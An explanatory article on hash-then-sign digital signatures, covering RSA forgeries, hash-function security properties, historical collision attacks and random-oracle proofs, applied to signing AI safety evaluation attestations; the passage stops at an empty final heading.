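# Hash-then-sign, the random oracle model, and trust in signed AI safety evaluations

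## What does it mean to hash a message and then sign it?

A digital signature is a string of bits attached to a message that lets anyone check who approved the message and whether someone has altered it since. Software updates, payment orders and the certificates that identify websites carry such signatures. Most signing software first runs the message through a hash function, a fixed public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string called the digest, and then signs the digest instead of the message itself. Cryptographers call this hash-then-sign. In some signature schemes hashing only saves time and space, but others, including the oldest and best known, are insecure without it.

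### Keys, signing and verifying

*New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) introduced the idea of a digital signature as an electronic replacement for the signed paper contract. Anyone should be able to recognise the signature as authentic, but only the signer should be able to produce it. The signature was meant to settle disputes between the parties as well as protect against outside thieves. A dishonest stockbroker might forge orders from clients to cover unauthorised trades, or a client might place an order, lose money on it and then deny having sent it. A password shared by the broker and client cannot settle such a dispute, because either could have used it.

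Their answer was to give each user a secret key that makes signatures and a public key, which the user publishes, that can only check them. Working out the secret key from the public one must take more computing than anyone could do. A signature scheme therefore has three procedures. The first generates a matching pair of keys, the second uses the secret key to produce a signature for a message, and the third uses the public key to check a message and its signature, returning "accept" or "reject".

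Diffie and Hellman proposed building digital signatures from what is now called a trapdoor permutation, a one-to-one function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can invert. The signer applies the inverse to the message to produce the signature. The verifier applies the function to the signature and checks whether the result is the message. They lacked a good function. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman supplied one the following year in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*, and it was named RSA after their initials.

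An RSA signer multiplies two large secret primes to get N and publishes N with an exponent e. The signer keeps secret a second exponent d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time, gives back the original number. The signature on a message m is s = m^d mod N, where "mod N" means that remainder, and the verifier checks that s^e mod N equals m. In practice, N is at least 2,048 bits long. A small example key has N = 61 × 53 = 3233, e = 17 and d = 2753. With this key, the signature on the message 2790 is 2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65, and anyone can check that 65^17 mod 3233 is 2790.

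### What counts as a forgery

For about a decade, cryptographers called signature schemes secure without saying against what. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) made the claim precise by separating what an attacker gets to see from what the attacker has to achieve. In the weakest attack, the attacker sees only the public key. In the strongest, the attacker picks messages one at a time, after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones, and the real signer signs them all. A notary public is in roughly the same position as that signer, having to sign more or less whatever people bring in. The attacker's most ambitious goal is to recover the secret key. A more modest goal is to forge a signature on one particular message chosen in advance (selective forgery), and the least ambitious is to forge a signature on any new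 message, even a meaningless one (existential forgery).

The security of a signature scheme can depend heavily on the kind of attack. In a scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the signature on a message is one of its square roots mod N. As Goldwasser and colleagues recount, an attacker who only sees signatures on known messages cannot forge one on a chosen message without being able to factor N. An attacker who can choose the messages to be signed, however, can easily factor N. With the toy modulus 3233, for example, the attacker picks 100, squares it to get 10,000 mod 3233 = 301, and asks for a signature on 301. That number has four square roots, and the signer does not know which one the attacker started from. If the signer returns 1808, the attacker adds 100 to get 1908, finds that 1908 and 3233 share the factor 53, and has broken the key. This works about half the time, and the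 attacker can try again if it fails.

The standard definition pairs the strongest attack with the easiest goal. Existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack means that an attacker who may obtain signatures on messages of their choice still cannot produce a valid signature on any new message. Kales (2022), in *Modern Public Key Cryptography*, sets it out as an experiment, which is easiest to follow as a game between an attacker and a challenger who plays the honest signer:

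1. The challenger generates a key pair and hands the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker sends a message. The challenger signs it, returns the signature and adds the message to a list Q. The attacker may repeat this move as often as time allows, choosing each message after seeing all the earlier signatures.
3. The attacker outputs a message m\* and a signature s\*.
4. The attacker wins if s\* passes verification for m\* and m\* is not on the list Q.

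A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's probability of winning is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length.

The rules are strict on the signer in one respect, because the forger can use any m\*, even gibberish. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that a nonsensical forgery may be only a minor nuisance. But the designer of a signature scheme can't know which strings a later application will treat as meaningful, and a random-looking string could be an encryption key or the digest of a contract. The definition therefore contains no notion of a meaningful message, as Kales points out.

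Copying an old signature does not count as forgery, because m\* must be new. A payment order presented twice is therefore validly signed both times, and the bank has to put a serial number in the message to catch the repeat.

The four moves also do not depend on whether a message is true. If the notary signs a false statement, it goes on the list Q like any other, and whoever passes it around has forged nothing. The recipient may conclude only that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these bits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes signatures in much the same way. They are used to detect unauthorised changes, authenticate the signatory, and give the recipient evidence to show a third party. A signature is not evidence that the signatory was careful, honest or right. Even the conclusion about who signed depends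 on the secret key staying secret, since a thief who copies the key can also sign with it.

### Signing without a hash

An attacker can win this game against plain RSA, as described above, by starting from the signature and working towards the message. Suppose the attacker chooses s = 2. Then 2^17 = 131,072, which leaves a remainder of 1752 when divided by 3233. So 2 is a valid signature on the message 1752, and the attacker got it without knowing d or asking the signer for anything. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the same attack works on every scheme that signs by inverting a trapdoor function directly, because verifying a signature means running the function forwards, which anyone can do.

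The attacker can't control which message comes out, and 1752 may be meaningless. A second weakness of RSA lets the attacker choose the message. The product of two signatures is a signature on the product of the two messages, because a^d × b^d = (ab)^d. Suppose the attacker wants a signature on the message 6, which the signer would refuse to sign, but the signer sees no harm in signing 2 and 3. The signature on 2 is 1027 and the signature on 3 is 1857. Their product is 1,907,139, which leaves 2902 on division by 3233, and 2902^17 mod 3233 is 6. The attacker now has a valid signature on a chosen message that the signer never saw. Both attacks work for an N of any size, so longer keys don't prevent them.

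An early remedy was to make valid messages rare, for example by requiring each to end in a long checksum, so that a number produced by such tricks would almost never look like a message. Hashing gives more protection, but how much more depends on which attacks the hash function can withstand.

### Three properties of a hash function

A hash function such as SHA-256 maps inputs of practically any length to digests of 256 bits. There are far more inputs than digests, so many inputs must share a digest. Security rests on nobody being able to find them, and cryptographers usually ask for three properties:

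- **Preimage resistance:** given a digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- **Second-preimage resistance:** given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest.
- **Collision resistance:** nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest, even when free to choose both.

Signatures depend directly on second-preimage resistance and collision resistance. If Mallory can find a second preimage of a contract that Alice has already signed, Alice's signature is equally valid on Mallory's version. If Mallory can find collisions, he can draw up a fair contract and a ruinous one with the same digest and offer Alice the fair one, and her signature on it will also be valid on the other. Finding a collision is far easier because Mallory can choose both documents. For an ideal hash function with an n-bit digest, trial and error takes about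 2^n attempts to find a preimage or second preimage, but only about 2^(n/2) to find a collision. For SHA-256, those figures are 2^256 and 2^128.

Rogaway and Shrimpton's *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* identifies seven reasonable ways to make these verbal definitions exact. Collision resistance is awkward to define because, for any fixed hash function that shortens its input, there is a very short program that prints a colliding pair already written into it. Even if nobody knows how to write that program, it exists, so a definition that says "no efficient program finds a collision" fails for every such function. The formal definition avoids this problem by drawing the function at random from a large family after the attacker's program is fixed. Practical hash functions are single fixed functions, so there is a small gap between theory and practice even before any signature is involved.

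The properties are also related less simply than textbooks suggest. Collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance under two of Rogaway and Shrimpton's three definitions of the latter, but not under the other. Whether it implies ordinary preimage resistance depends on how much the function compresses its input. The implication is strong for a function that maps 256 bits to 128, and it vanishes for one that barely shortens its input. The function that returns its input unchanged shows why, since it has no collisions but anyone can invert it.

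### Shortening a message and securing a scheme

Hashing does two different jobs in signatures, and they ask different things of the hash function.

One purpose of hashing is to shorten the message for a signature scheme that is already secure. Diffie and Hellman described this use in 1976 for a scheme suggested to them by Leslie Lamport, in which the signer prepares two secret random strings for each bit of the message and reveals one of them, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. If each string is about 100 bits long, the signature is about 100 times as long as the message. They therefore proposed mapping a million-bit message to a digest of about 50 bits and signing the digest, which shortens the signature to about 5,000 bits. They saw that the mapping would need what is now called second-preimage resistance, but they did not ask for collision resistance. A 50-bit digest provides very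 little, since a collision would be expected after about 2^25 (33 million) attempts, which a modern computer can make easily.

This use is safe if the hash function is collision-resistant, as Kales shows. If the forged message has the same digest as a message the signer did sign, the forger has found a collision. If its digest is new, the forger has forged a signature in the original scheme, which by assumption nobody can do. The hash function therefore only has to preserve the security of the original scheme.

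The other job is to create that security by turning a bare trapdoor permutation such as RSA into a scheme that is secure in the game. The signer now computes s = H(m)^d mod N, where H is the hash function, and the verifier checks that s^e mod N equals H(m). In the toy example, starting from s = 2 still gives 1752, but 1752 is now a digest, so the attacker has to find a message that hashes to it. With a real key, preimage resistance makes this infeasible, although trial and error would work here because there are only 3,233 possible digests. The multiplication trick is harder to rule out. Signatures on two messages a and b still multiply to a valid signature on any message whose digest is H(a) × H(b) mod N. The scheme is therefore safe only if it is infeasible to find three messages whose digests are related in this way, which none of the three usual hash properties guarantees.

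The difficulty affected real standards. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, examined a widely used format in which the signer took a 128-bit digest, put a long fixed pattern of bits in front of it to fill the space, and applied RSA. This padding preserves the hash function's collision resistance. But it can produce at most 2^128 values, all with the same rigid structure, out of roughly 2^1024 for the keys of the time. RSA is usually assumed to be hard to invert at a point drawn at random from the whole range, which doesn't imply that it is hard to invert on such a small, structured subset. Bellare and Rogaway knew of no attack on the format, but they objected that nobody could prove there was none, even if the underlying hash function were perfect.

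In earlier work they had proposed an alternative, the full-domain hash, which hashes the message onto the whole range of the trapdoor permutation and then inverts the permutation on the result. They proved this scheme unforgeable under the standard assumption that RSA is hard to invert, provided that the hash function behaves like a random oracle. A random oracle is an imaginary public function that answers each new input with a value drawn uniformly at random and gives the same answer whenever that input is repeated. This is a far stronger requirement than collision resistance, and no real hash function literally meets it. The theory of signatures uses the random oracle here because the scheme relies on the hash itself for security.

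### Signing a verdict about an AI system

A safety attestation is a signed statement that an identified AI system x received a stated verdict v from a stated evaluation carried out by some evaluator E. The issuer could be a developer or an outside testing body, and the relying party, meaning whoever acts on the statement, could be a customer, a regulator or another program. These attestations don't need a new kind of signature, so an issuer would ordinarily use existing standards and software. In NIST's general description of signing, the signature algorithm takes the message's hash, or digest, as input. Hashing also solves a size problem, since an attestation may cover many gigabytes of test logs or model files, while one RSA operation with a 2,048-bit modulus handles a single number of at most 2,048 bits. If the issuer signs with RSA, the hash both shortens the message and helps prevent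 forgeries that exploit RSA's algebraic structure.

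## When is a collision-resistant hash enough for a secure signature?

A collision-resistant hash is enough if it only shortens the message for a signature scheme that is already secure, and a short proof makes this precise. So not every hash-then-sign scheme needs a random oracle, although the case of RSA might suggest otherwise.

### Signing the digest with a secure scheme

Let S be a signature scheme that can sign any n-bit string, and let H be a hash function with n-bit digests. The combined scheme signs a message m of any length by computing H(m) and signing that with S. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, proves that for every attacker A on the combined scheme,

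P(A forges in the combined scheme) ≤ P(B forges in S) + P(C finds a collision in H).

B and C are two programs that each run A as a subroutine, and the proof consists mostly of writing them down:

1. B attacks S. It receives a public key from the challenger and starts A with it. Whenever A requests a signature on a message mᵢ, B computes H(mᵢ), gets the challenger's signature on that digest and passes it to A. When A outputs a message m\* and a signature s\*, B outputs H(m\*) and s\*.
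2. C looks for collisions. It generates its own key pair for S, so it can answer A's requests without outside help. When A outputs m\*, C checks whether some earlier mᵢ has the same digest and, if so, outputs the two messages.

Whether B or C runs it, A receives exactly what it would receive in a real attack, so it succeeds just as often. When it succeeds, m\* is a message nobody signed and s\* is a valid signature under S on H(m\*). Kales's two cases then apply. If H(m\*) is the digest of an earlier message, C has found a collision, and if it is new, B has forged a signature in S. If A succeeds 1% of the time, B or C must succeed at least 0.5% of the time. Both run only slightly longer than A.

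The proof uses only the collision resistance of H, so H does not have to look random. Suppose G(m) is the first 100 bits of m followed by the SHA-256 digest of m. G reveals part of the message, which a random oracle would not do. But any collision in G is also a collision in SHA-256, so if SHA-256 is collision-resistant, G is safe to use with a secure signature scheme that accepts 356-bit strings.

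A theorem of the form "if a forger exists, then a collision finder exists" would be trivially true for a fixed function such as SHA-256, because a collision finder exists even if nobody can write it. Rogaway avoids this problem by giving an explicit recipe for turning a working forger into either a collision or a forgery in S. Anyone who has a forger can follow the recipe, even if they can only run the forger and not inspect it. So if nobody can find collisions in SHA-256 and S is secure, nobody can have a working forger. The argument applies to a single fixed function, without treating SHA-256 as a random draw from a large family.

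### Inverting RSA on the digest

The inequality still holds when S is plain RSA, but it no longer guarantees any security, because anyone, including B, can forge plain RSA signatures.

The simplest demonstration that collision resistance is not enough uses the identity map, H(m) = m, on the numbers below N. It has no collisions, but hashing with it leaves the message unchanged, so every forgery against plain RSA still works. Bellare and Rogaway's textbook chapter *Digital signatures* gives the shortest forgery, in which the number 1 is a valid signature on the message 1 because 1^e = 1.

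A collision-resistant hash that is hard to invert, unlike the identity map, can still make signatures insecure. Let H(m) = m^e mod N, using the signer's own public key. This function has no collisions, because RSA is one-to-one, and it is hard to invert if RSA is. But signing undoes the hash, so the signature on m is (m^e)^d mod N = m. Anyone can therefore forge a signature on any message by using the message itself as the signature. With the toy key N = 3233, e = 17 and d = 2753, the message 65 hashes to 2790, and its signature is 2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65.

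This function doesn't shorten its input, but hashing the message first fixes that. Let H(m) = h(m)^e mod N, where h is SHA-256. Now H accepts messages of any length, a collision in H would be a collision in SHA-256, and inverting H would mean inverting SHA-256. But the signature on m is h(m), its SHA-256 digest, which anyone can compute.

No designer would choose such a function, and practical hash functions don't depend on the signer's key. But H is collision resistant and one-way and the scheme is still forgeable, so the scheme's security can't be proved from those two properties and the hardness of RSA alone. Dodis, Oliveira and Pietrzak, in *On the Generic Insecurity of the Full Domain Hash*, note that similar artificial counterexamples exist for other properties that real functions can have, such as pseudorandomness. They describe this as a consequence of inverting a trapdoor permutation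 on the hash instead of signing the hash with a secure scheme. The security proof for the full-domain hash therefore assumes a random oracle.

Bellare and Rogaway point out that a designer can list the attacks on plain RSA and choose a hash and a padding that stop each of them, but this only identifies necessary properties. These may not be sufficient, because the list may leave out an attack nobody has thought of yet.

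### Forgeries that need no collision

An international signature standard had this problem. The attack on it goes back to 1985, when Desmedt and Odlyzko, in *A chosen text attack on the RSA cryptosystem*, showed how to use many answers from the holder of an RSA key to compute ones the holder never gave. They wrote mainly about decryption but noted that a similar procedure works for signatures.

The signature version extends the multiplication trick. Suppose four messages have the digests 6, 10, 21 and 35, and the signer inverts RSA directly on them. Since 10 × 21 = 6 × 35, an attacker who has signatures on the first three can multiply those on 10 and 21, divide by the one on 6 (all modulo N), and get a valid signature on 35. Real digests are much larger, so the attacker has to search for such relations systematically:

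1. Choose a list of small primes, say the first million.
2. Hash message after message and keep those whose digests factor completely into primes on the list.
3. Write each such digest as a row of exponents, one for each prime. Once there are more rows than primes, linear algebra is certain to find a row that is a combination of the others. The exponents only matter modulo e, because the attacker already knows the e-th root of p^e, which is p.
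4. Obtain signatures on the other messages in that combination and multiply them together to get the missing one.

The cost depends mostly on the size of the numbers to be factored and hardly at all on the length of N, because smaller numbers are much more likely to have only small prime factors. Coron, Naccache and colleagues estimated in *Practical Cryptanalysis of ISO/IEC 9796-2 and EMV Signatures* that in 2009 the search would cost about US$470 on rented computers for 160-bit numbers and US$20 million for 256-bit ones. Applying RSA to a bare 160-bit digest would therefore have been unsafe, however long the key.

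The standard ISO/IEC 9796-2 seemed to avoid this by padding the number to the full length of N. The signer put a fixed byte first, then part of the message, then the digest, then another fixed byte. In 1999 Coron, Naccache and Stern showed how to attack this padding. The attacker can choose the message part so that a fixed multiple of the padded number is very close to a multiple of N. The difference is only slightly longer than the digest, and the attacker can try to factor it instead of the padded number. They estimated that the attack would take 2^61 operations for a 160-bit digest. The standard's maintainers responded by requiring digests of at least 160 bits.

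Ten years later Coron and colleagues carried out the attack on the amended standard. They used SHA-1 and a 2,048-bit modulus that nobody had factored, and cut the numbers to be factored to 170 bits. A newer algorithm for finding numbers with only small prime factors was about a thousand times faster than the earlier trial division. On 19 rented Amazon servers they computed about 16 trillion digests and collected 1,050,667 usable relations among the first 1,048,576 primes. The search took just over two days and cost about US$800, and an ordinary PC did the linear algebra in 16 hours. They used e = 2 and expected the attack to take no longer with odd exponents.

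The only difficult part of the attack is getting somebody to sign 432,903 messages of the attacker's choosing. Coron and colleagues found that a similar attack on the signatures used with bank cards would cost about US$45,000 to compute, but considered the 730 million cards in use safe because no issuer would sign the necessary messages. An automated service that signs whatever its customers submit wouldn't have that protection.

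The attack required only that some digests lead to numbers with small factors, not that anyone find a SHA-1 collision, so a random oracle with 160-bit outputs would have been just as vulnerable in the same format. The format was weak because the digest filled so little of the number. Coron and colleagues note that the format does have a random-oracle proof for e = 2 if the digest is at least two-thirds as long as the modulus, which would mean about 1,366 bits here. A new edition replaced the one they attacked, ISO/IEC (2002), in 2010.

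### When collision resistance fails

The composition theorem's guarantee depends on the hash function being collision-resistant. MD5, which produces 128-bit digests, was once among the most widely used hash functions. In 2004 Wang and Yu published two different 128-byte messages with the same MD5 digest. Such pairs were of limited use to a forger because the two messages had to be identical before and after the colliding bytes. Two years later Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger removed that limit with chosen-prefix collisions. They could start from two different texts of their choice and append bytes to each until the digests matched.

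Some certification authorities, the companies that sign websites' certificates, kept using MD5. In December 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues announced in *MD5 considered harmful today* that they had created a certificate that made them a certification authority. Browsers would have trusted any website certificate they issued with it. They had prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, one for an ordinary website and one for an authority. They bought the first from a commercial authority and copied its signature onto the second, without breaking the RSA key or the signing operation.

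The hard part was guessing the serial number and the period of validity in advance, since the authority fills these in, not the customer, and a wrong guess would change the digest. The attackers also had to fit the colliding bytes into a public key of at most 2,048 bits, the longest the authority accepted. Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues, in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*, describe how they reduced the computation to less than a day on 215 PlayStation 3 consoles. The method can run with about 2^49 evaluations of MD5's core function, compared with the 2^64 that trial and error would need for an ideal 128-bit hash. The attackers succeeded after a moderate number of attempts. As a precaution, they made a certificate that browsers would accept only if their clocks were set back to August 2004.

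Flame, espionage software discovered in the Middle East in 2012, used a forged Microsoft signature to pose as a Windows update. Its makers had obtained a certificate from a Microsoft licensing service that still signed with MD5, and had used a chosen-prefix collision to make that certificate's signature also valid on a certificate of their own. Stevens examined the colliding bytes and concluded that they came from an unpublished variant of the attack.

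SHA-1, with 160-bit digests, lasted longer. In 2017, researchers at the Dutch institute CWI and at Google produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. This took about 2^63 evaluations of SHA-1, and they estimated that the heaviest stage would cost roughly US$110,000 on the cheapest cloud servers. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin published a chosen-prefix collision, the more dangerous kind. The computation took two months on 900 graphics cards and cost about US$75,000, though they estimated that a repeat would cost US$45,000. They used the collision to make two PGP keys (used to sign and encrypt email) that had different owners' names but the same SHA-1 digest, so a signature certifying one key was also valid for the other.

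SHA-256 has resisted attack much better. Cryptanalysts measure progress by how many of its 64 steps they can attack, and in 2024 Yingxin Li and colleagues presented the first practical collision for a 31-step version. SHA-3 has a quite different internal design, and researchers have found collisions in versions reduced to five of its 24 rounds. Neither attack extends to the full function. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reviewed the available signature schemes in mid-2026 and still considered hash functions well understood and schemes that rely only on them the conservative choice.

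SHA-1 and MD5 also looked collision-resistant at first. But collision resistance is a definite claim about a public function, so anyone can confirm that it is false by hashing two colliding files.

### Randomising the hash

A signer can also reduce the damage in advance by relying on a weaker property than collision resistance. To create the rogue certificate, the attackers had to know the entire first certificate before the authority signed it. Stevens and colleagues point out that an unpredictable serial number near the beginning would have stopped them.

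Randomised hashing builds this protection into the signature. The signer draws a fresh random key r for each message, computes the digest H_r(m), signs r together with the digest, and sends r along with the signature. The hash function now needs only target collision resistance, which Naor and Yung introduced in 1989. In this definition, the attacker commits to a message m, then receives a random r, and wins by finding a different message with the same digest under that r. An attacker can no longer prepare a fair contract and a ruinous one with the same digest in advance, because they don't know which r the signer will draw.

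Mironov gives the proof in *Collision-resistant No More*, closely following the composition theorem. If an attacker can forge in the inner scheme with probability at most ε_S and win the new hash game with probability at most ε_H, the chance of a forgery after q signatures is at most ε_S + q·ε_H. The factor q appears because the proof involves guessing which of the q signed messages the forgery will collide with. Target collision resistance is also a weaker assumption in theory than collision resistance. Cryptographers can build target collision-resistant functions from any one-way function, but Simon showed in 1998 that no black-box construction from one-way functions yields collision resistance.

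The signature is longer because r has to be sent with it. Mironov avoids the extra length for several schemes, including RSA-PSS, by using a random value that the signature already contains.

Randomised hashing protects an honest signer from collisions found by others, but it gives relying parties less protection against a dishonest signer. Pointcheval and Stern (2000), in *Security Arguments for Digital Signatures and Blind Signatures*, mention the older requirement that even the signer should be unable to find two messages with the same digest, so that nobody can sign one document and later claim to have signed another. A signer who chooses the random value r can search for an r and two messages that collide under it. Full collision resistance is therefore still worth having if the relying party has reason to distrust the signer.

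### Where the schemes in use idealise a hash

Most signature schemes in use today use a hash function in signing, and their security proofs make different assumptions about that function. RSA-PSS, designed by Bellare and Rogaway, mixes the message with a random value and spreads the result over nearly the whole range of the RSA function. ECDSA and Ed25519 use elliptic curves. ML-DSA, based on lattices, and SLH-DSA, based on hash functions, are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break the other three.

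| Scheme | Is the hash idealised in the proof? | Where? |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-PSS | Yes | In all the hash functions that build the padded number |
| ECDSA | Not in Brown's proof | Brown idealises the elliptic-curve group instead |
| Ed25519 | Yes | In the hash that produces the challenge |
| ML-DSA | Yes | In the hash that produces the challenge |
| SLH-DSA | Not in the main theorem | In estimates of how strong its hash functions are |

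RSA-PSS is closest to the full-domain hash. If we model its hash functions as random oracles, forging a signature is about as hard as inverting RSA. *On the Impossibility of Instantiating PSS in the Standard Model* extends the negative results of Dodis and colleagues to PSS, so this dependence on random oracles will be hard to remove by general methods.

Daniel Brown's 2005 security proof for ECDSA requires the hash function only to be collision resistant and have nearly uniform outputs. He idealised the elliptic-curve group instead of the hash function, assuming that an attacker can combine the group's elements but learn nothing from how they are written.

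Ed25519 is a variant of a signature scheme by Claus Schnorr. Pointcheval and Stern proved Schnorr's scheme secure in the random oracle model. In that scheme, the signer has a secret number x and picks a fresh secret number K for each signature. The signer publishes a commitment to K, hashes it together with the message to get a challenge c, and answers with s = K + cx mod q, where q is a large prime. The proof runs a successful forger twice with the same commitment, but the random oracle returns a different challenge c′ the second time, so the second answer is s′ = K + c′x mod q. Subtracting one equation from the other yields x = (s − s′)/(c − c′) mod q, so the forger has in effect computed the secret key from the public one. The proof requires changing the hash function's answer between runs, which is impossible with SHA-512, the function Ed25519 uses.

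The usual proofs for ML-DSA follow a similar pattern, with lattices in place of the group and an oracle that a quantum attacker can query. SLH-DSA comes closest to avoiding an idealised hash. Its main theorem assumes that its hash functions have several specific properties, some related to target collision resistance, but cryptographers still model the functions as random when they estimate how hard those properties are to break.

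The composition theorem still applies to these schemes, because it takes the unforgeability of the inner scheme as given, whatever assumptions lie behind it. NIST's standards for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA include versions that sign a digest computed beforehand, and collision resistance is enough for that extra hash. So the issuer of a safety attestation can hash its test logs with SHA-256 and sign the digest with any of the five schemes without assuming that this first hash behaves like a random oracle.

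## How does the random-oracle proof of unforgeability work?

The full-domain hash signs the digest with a bare trapdoor permutation, so the composition theorem doesn't apply and the scheme's security has to come from the hash. Bellare and Rogaway proved it secure in 1993, in the paper that formally introduced the random oracle model, and worked out exact bounds in 1996. Their proof turns any successful forger into a program that inverts the trapdoor permutation.

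### A hash function that everyone has to query

In the random oracle model, the signer, the verifier and the attacker can evaluate the hash function only by sending inputs to an oracle and receiving its answers. Reyzin's *More on Signatures and the Public-Key Infrastructure* adds one step to the start of the forgery game, in which the challenger picks the hash function uniformly at random from all possible functions.

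The challenger does not have to write out that infinite table. Kakvi and Kiltz, in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, use an equivalent game in which the challenger keeps a list of past answers and draws each new answer only when someone first asks for it, so H(m) is undetermined until then. The attacker can't tell the difference, because queries are the only way to learn anything about H.

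The full-domain hash scheme uses a trapdoor permutation f on a set D and a hash function H that maps messages of any length to D. The signature on m is s = f⁻¹(H(m)), and the verifier checks that f(s) = H(m). For RSA, D is essentially the set of numbers below the modulus N. A practical version would need digests much longer than SHA-256 provides, but an implementer could produce them by hashing the message several times with a counter and joining the results.

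### Turning a forger into an inverter

Suppose F is a program that forges full-domain-hash signatures with probability ε, after at most q_h hash queries and q_s signature requests. The reduction is a second program, the inverter, which receives the public function f and a random target y from D. To find f⁻¹(y) without the secret key, the inverter runs F and answers its hash queries and signature requests in place of the oracle and the signer.

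We can assume that F asks for the hash of a message before requesting a signature on it or forging one, because the inverter can make any missing query itself. The oracle then receives at most q = q_h + q_s + 1 different messages. In Reyzin's version, the inverter works as follows:

1. It picks a random number k between 1 and q and gives F the public key.
2. When F asks for the hash of the i-th new message mᵢ, the inverter normally picks a random sᵢ from D, remembers it and answers f(sᵢ). If i = k, it answers y instead.
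3. When F requests a signature on mᵢ, the inverter returns sᵢ. If i = k, it has no signature to return and gives up.
4. When F outputs a forgery s\* on a message m\*, the inverter checks whether m\* is the k-th message. If so, it outputs s\*, and otherwise it gives up.

The signatures in step 3 are valid because the inverter has set H(mᵢ) to f(sᵢ). As in the attack on plain RSA, the inverter chooses the signature first and applies f to it, but here it can make the result the digest of the message F queried.

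With the toy key N = 3233 and e = 17, suppose F queries the hash of "pay Bob". The inverter picks 2 and answers with 2^17 mod 3233 = 1752. If F later requests a signature on "pay Bob", the inverter returns 2. Now suppose the inverter's target is y = 2790, it gives 2790 as the hash of another message, and F forges a signature on that message. The forgery must be 65, since 65^17 mod 3233 = 2790, so the inverter has found the inverse of 2790 without knowing d.

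Until the inverter gives up, F receives exactly what it would in a real attack, namely random hash values and correct signatures on them, so it has no information about which message received y. F forges with probability ε, and the forgery is then on the k-th message with probability at least 1/q. In that case the inverter has not given up in step 3, because F may not request a signature on the message it forges. The inverter therefore succeeds with probability at least ε/q. Its running time is F's plus roughly one evaluation of f per hash query. If no program with that much time can invert f with probability above ε′, then ε is at most q·ε′.

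### Where the proof needs an ideal hash

The inverter has to see every message that F hashes so that it can count to k and remember a signature for each message. In the random oracle model it sees them all, because F can evaluate H only by asking the oracle. A forger for a real scheme would compute SHA-256 digests itself, so the inverter would see only the signature requests and the final forgery.

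Even an inverter that could observe those computations would fail, because it also has to choose the hash function's answers, which cryptographers call programming the oracle. The target y is given to the inverter as input and is unrelated to m_k until the inverter assigns it as that message's digest. But the SHA-256 digest of a message is the same for everyone, so F could detect a false answer by recomputing it. If the inverter returned the real digests, it would have to sign digests it hadn't chosen, which means inverting f on each of them, the very problem it was trying to solve.

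The chosen answers must also look uniform, because F might stop forging if they differed from a random oracle's. The target y is uniform because the inversion problem uses a random target. Each f(sᵢ) is uniform because sᵢ is uniform and f is one-to-one on D. This is why the hash has to cover the whole range. In the older RSA format that Bellare and Rogaway criticised, a random f(sᵢ) would have the required pattern with a probability of only about 2^-896, so the inverter would almost never produce an acceptable answer.

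A real hash function's outputs may well be indistinguishable from uniform ones on the inputs an attacker tries. But the function is a fixed, public procedure that people run privately, so it lets no one see other people's evaluations or choose the results. Reyzin adds a counting argument that no practical function is a typical random function either. There are 2^(2^n) functions from n-bit strings to single bits, so writing down a typical one takes 2^n bits. For 256-bit inputs that is 2^256 bits, whereas a short program computes SHA-256.

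The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee than the composition theorem does. Rogaway's recipe works on a forger for a scheme that uses SHA-256, but this reduction can't turn a forger against a full-domain hash built from SHA-256 into a way to invert RSA. The proof rules out forgers that would work equally well if a random function replaced the hash function, but not forgers that exploit the hash function's code. Cryptographers have constructed artificial schemes for which such a forger always exists.

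Reyzin calls the random oracle model a "funny fake model" and regards its use as an admission of failure, because many schemes seem secure but nobody can prove them so in the standard model. Still, the proof shows that an attack that treats the hash as a black box, such as multiplying signatures together, can't succeed against the full-domain hash unless it also inverts RSA. Designers therefore don't have to list such attacks and block them one at a time.

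### How strong is the guarantee?

The factor q in the bound comes from the guess in step 1, and it can be enormous. Attackers can compute hashes on their own machines, so 2^60 hash queries is a reasonable allowance for a powerful one. Signatures have to come from the signer, and 2^30 of them, about a billion, is already generous. Suppose the best inverter with comparable resources succeeds with probability 2^-112. The original bound then gives

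ε ≤ (2^60 + 2^30 + 1) × 2^-112 ≈ 2^-52.

Jean-Sébastien Coron improved this for RSA in 2000 by planting the target y in many answers instead of one. His proof uses the same multiplicative structure that makes plain RSA forgeable. For each new message, his inverter picks a random r. With probability p it answers r^e mod N, and it can then sign the message with r. With probability 1 − p it answers y·r^e mod N. It can't sign that message, but a forgery s\* on it reveals the inverse of y, which is s\*/r mod N, because (s\*/r)^e = y mod N.

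Coron's inverter succeeds if F's signature requests all fall on messages it can sign and the forgery falls on one it can't. The probability of this is at least p^(q_s) × (1 − p), which is largest at p = q_s/(q_s + 1), where it is about 1/(2.72·q_s). (The number 2.72 is the base of natural logarithms, not the RSA exponent.) The number of hash queries has disappeared from the loss, and the example becomes

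ε ≤ 2.72 × 2^30 × 2^-112 ≈ 2^-81.

For an issuer that signs only about a thousand safety attestations with a key, q_s is 2^10 and the same formula gives about 2^-101.

The proof gives these figures as upper limits on what an attacker could achieve, so a weak limit does not mean that an attack exists. But a weak limit matters to anyone who uses the proof to choose key lengths. Kakvi and Kiltz calculate that 80-bit security against an attacker with 2^30 signatures would require a modulus of about 2,432 bits if the reduction loses a factor of q_s, but only 1,248 bits if the reduction is tight, meaning that it loses almost nothing.

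### Can the loss be avoided?

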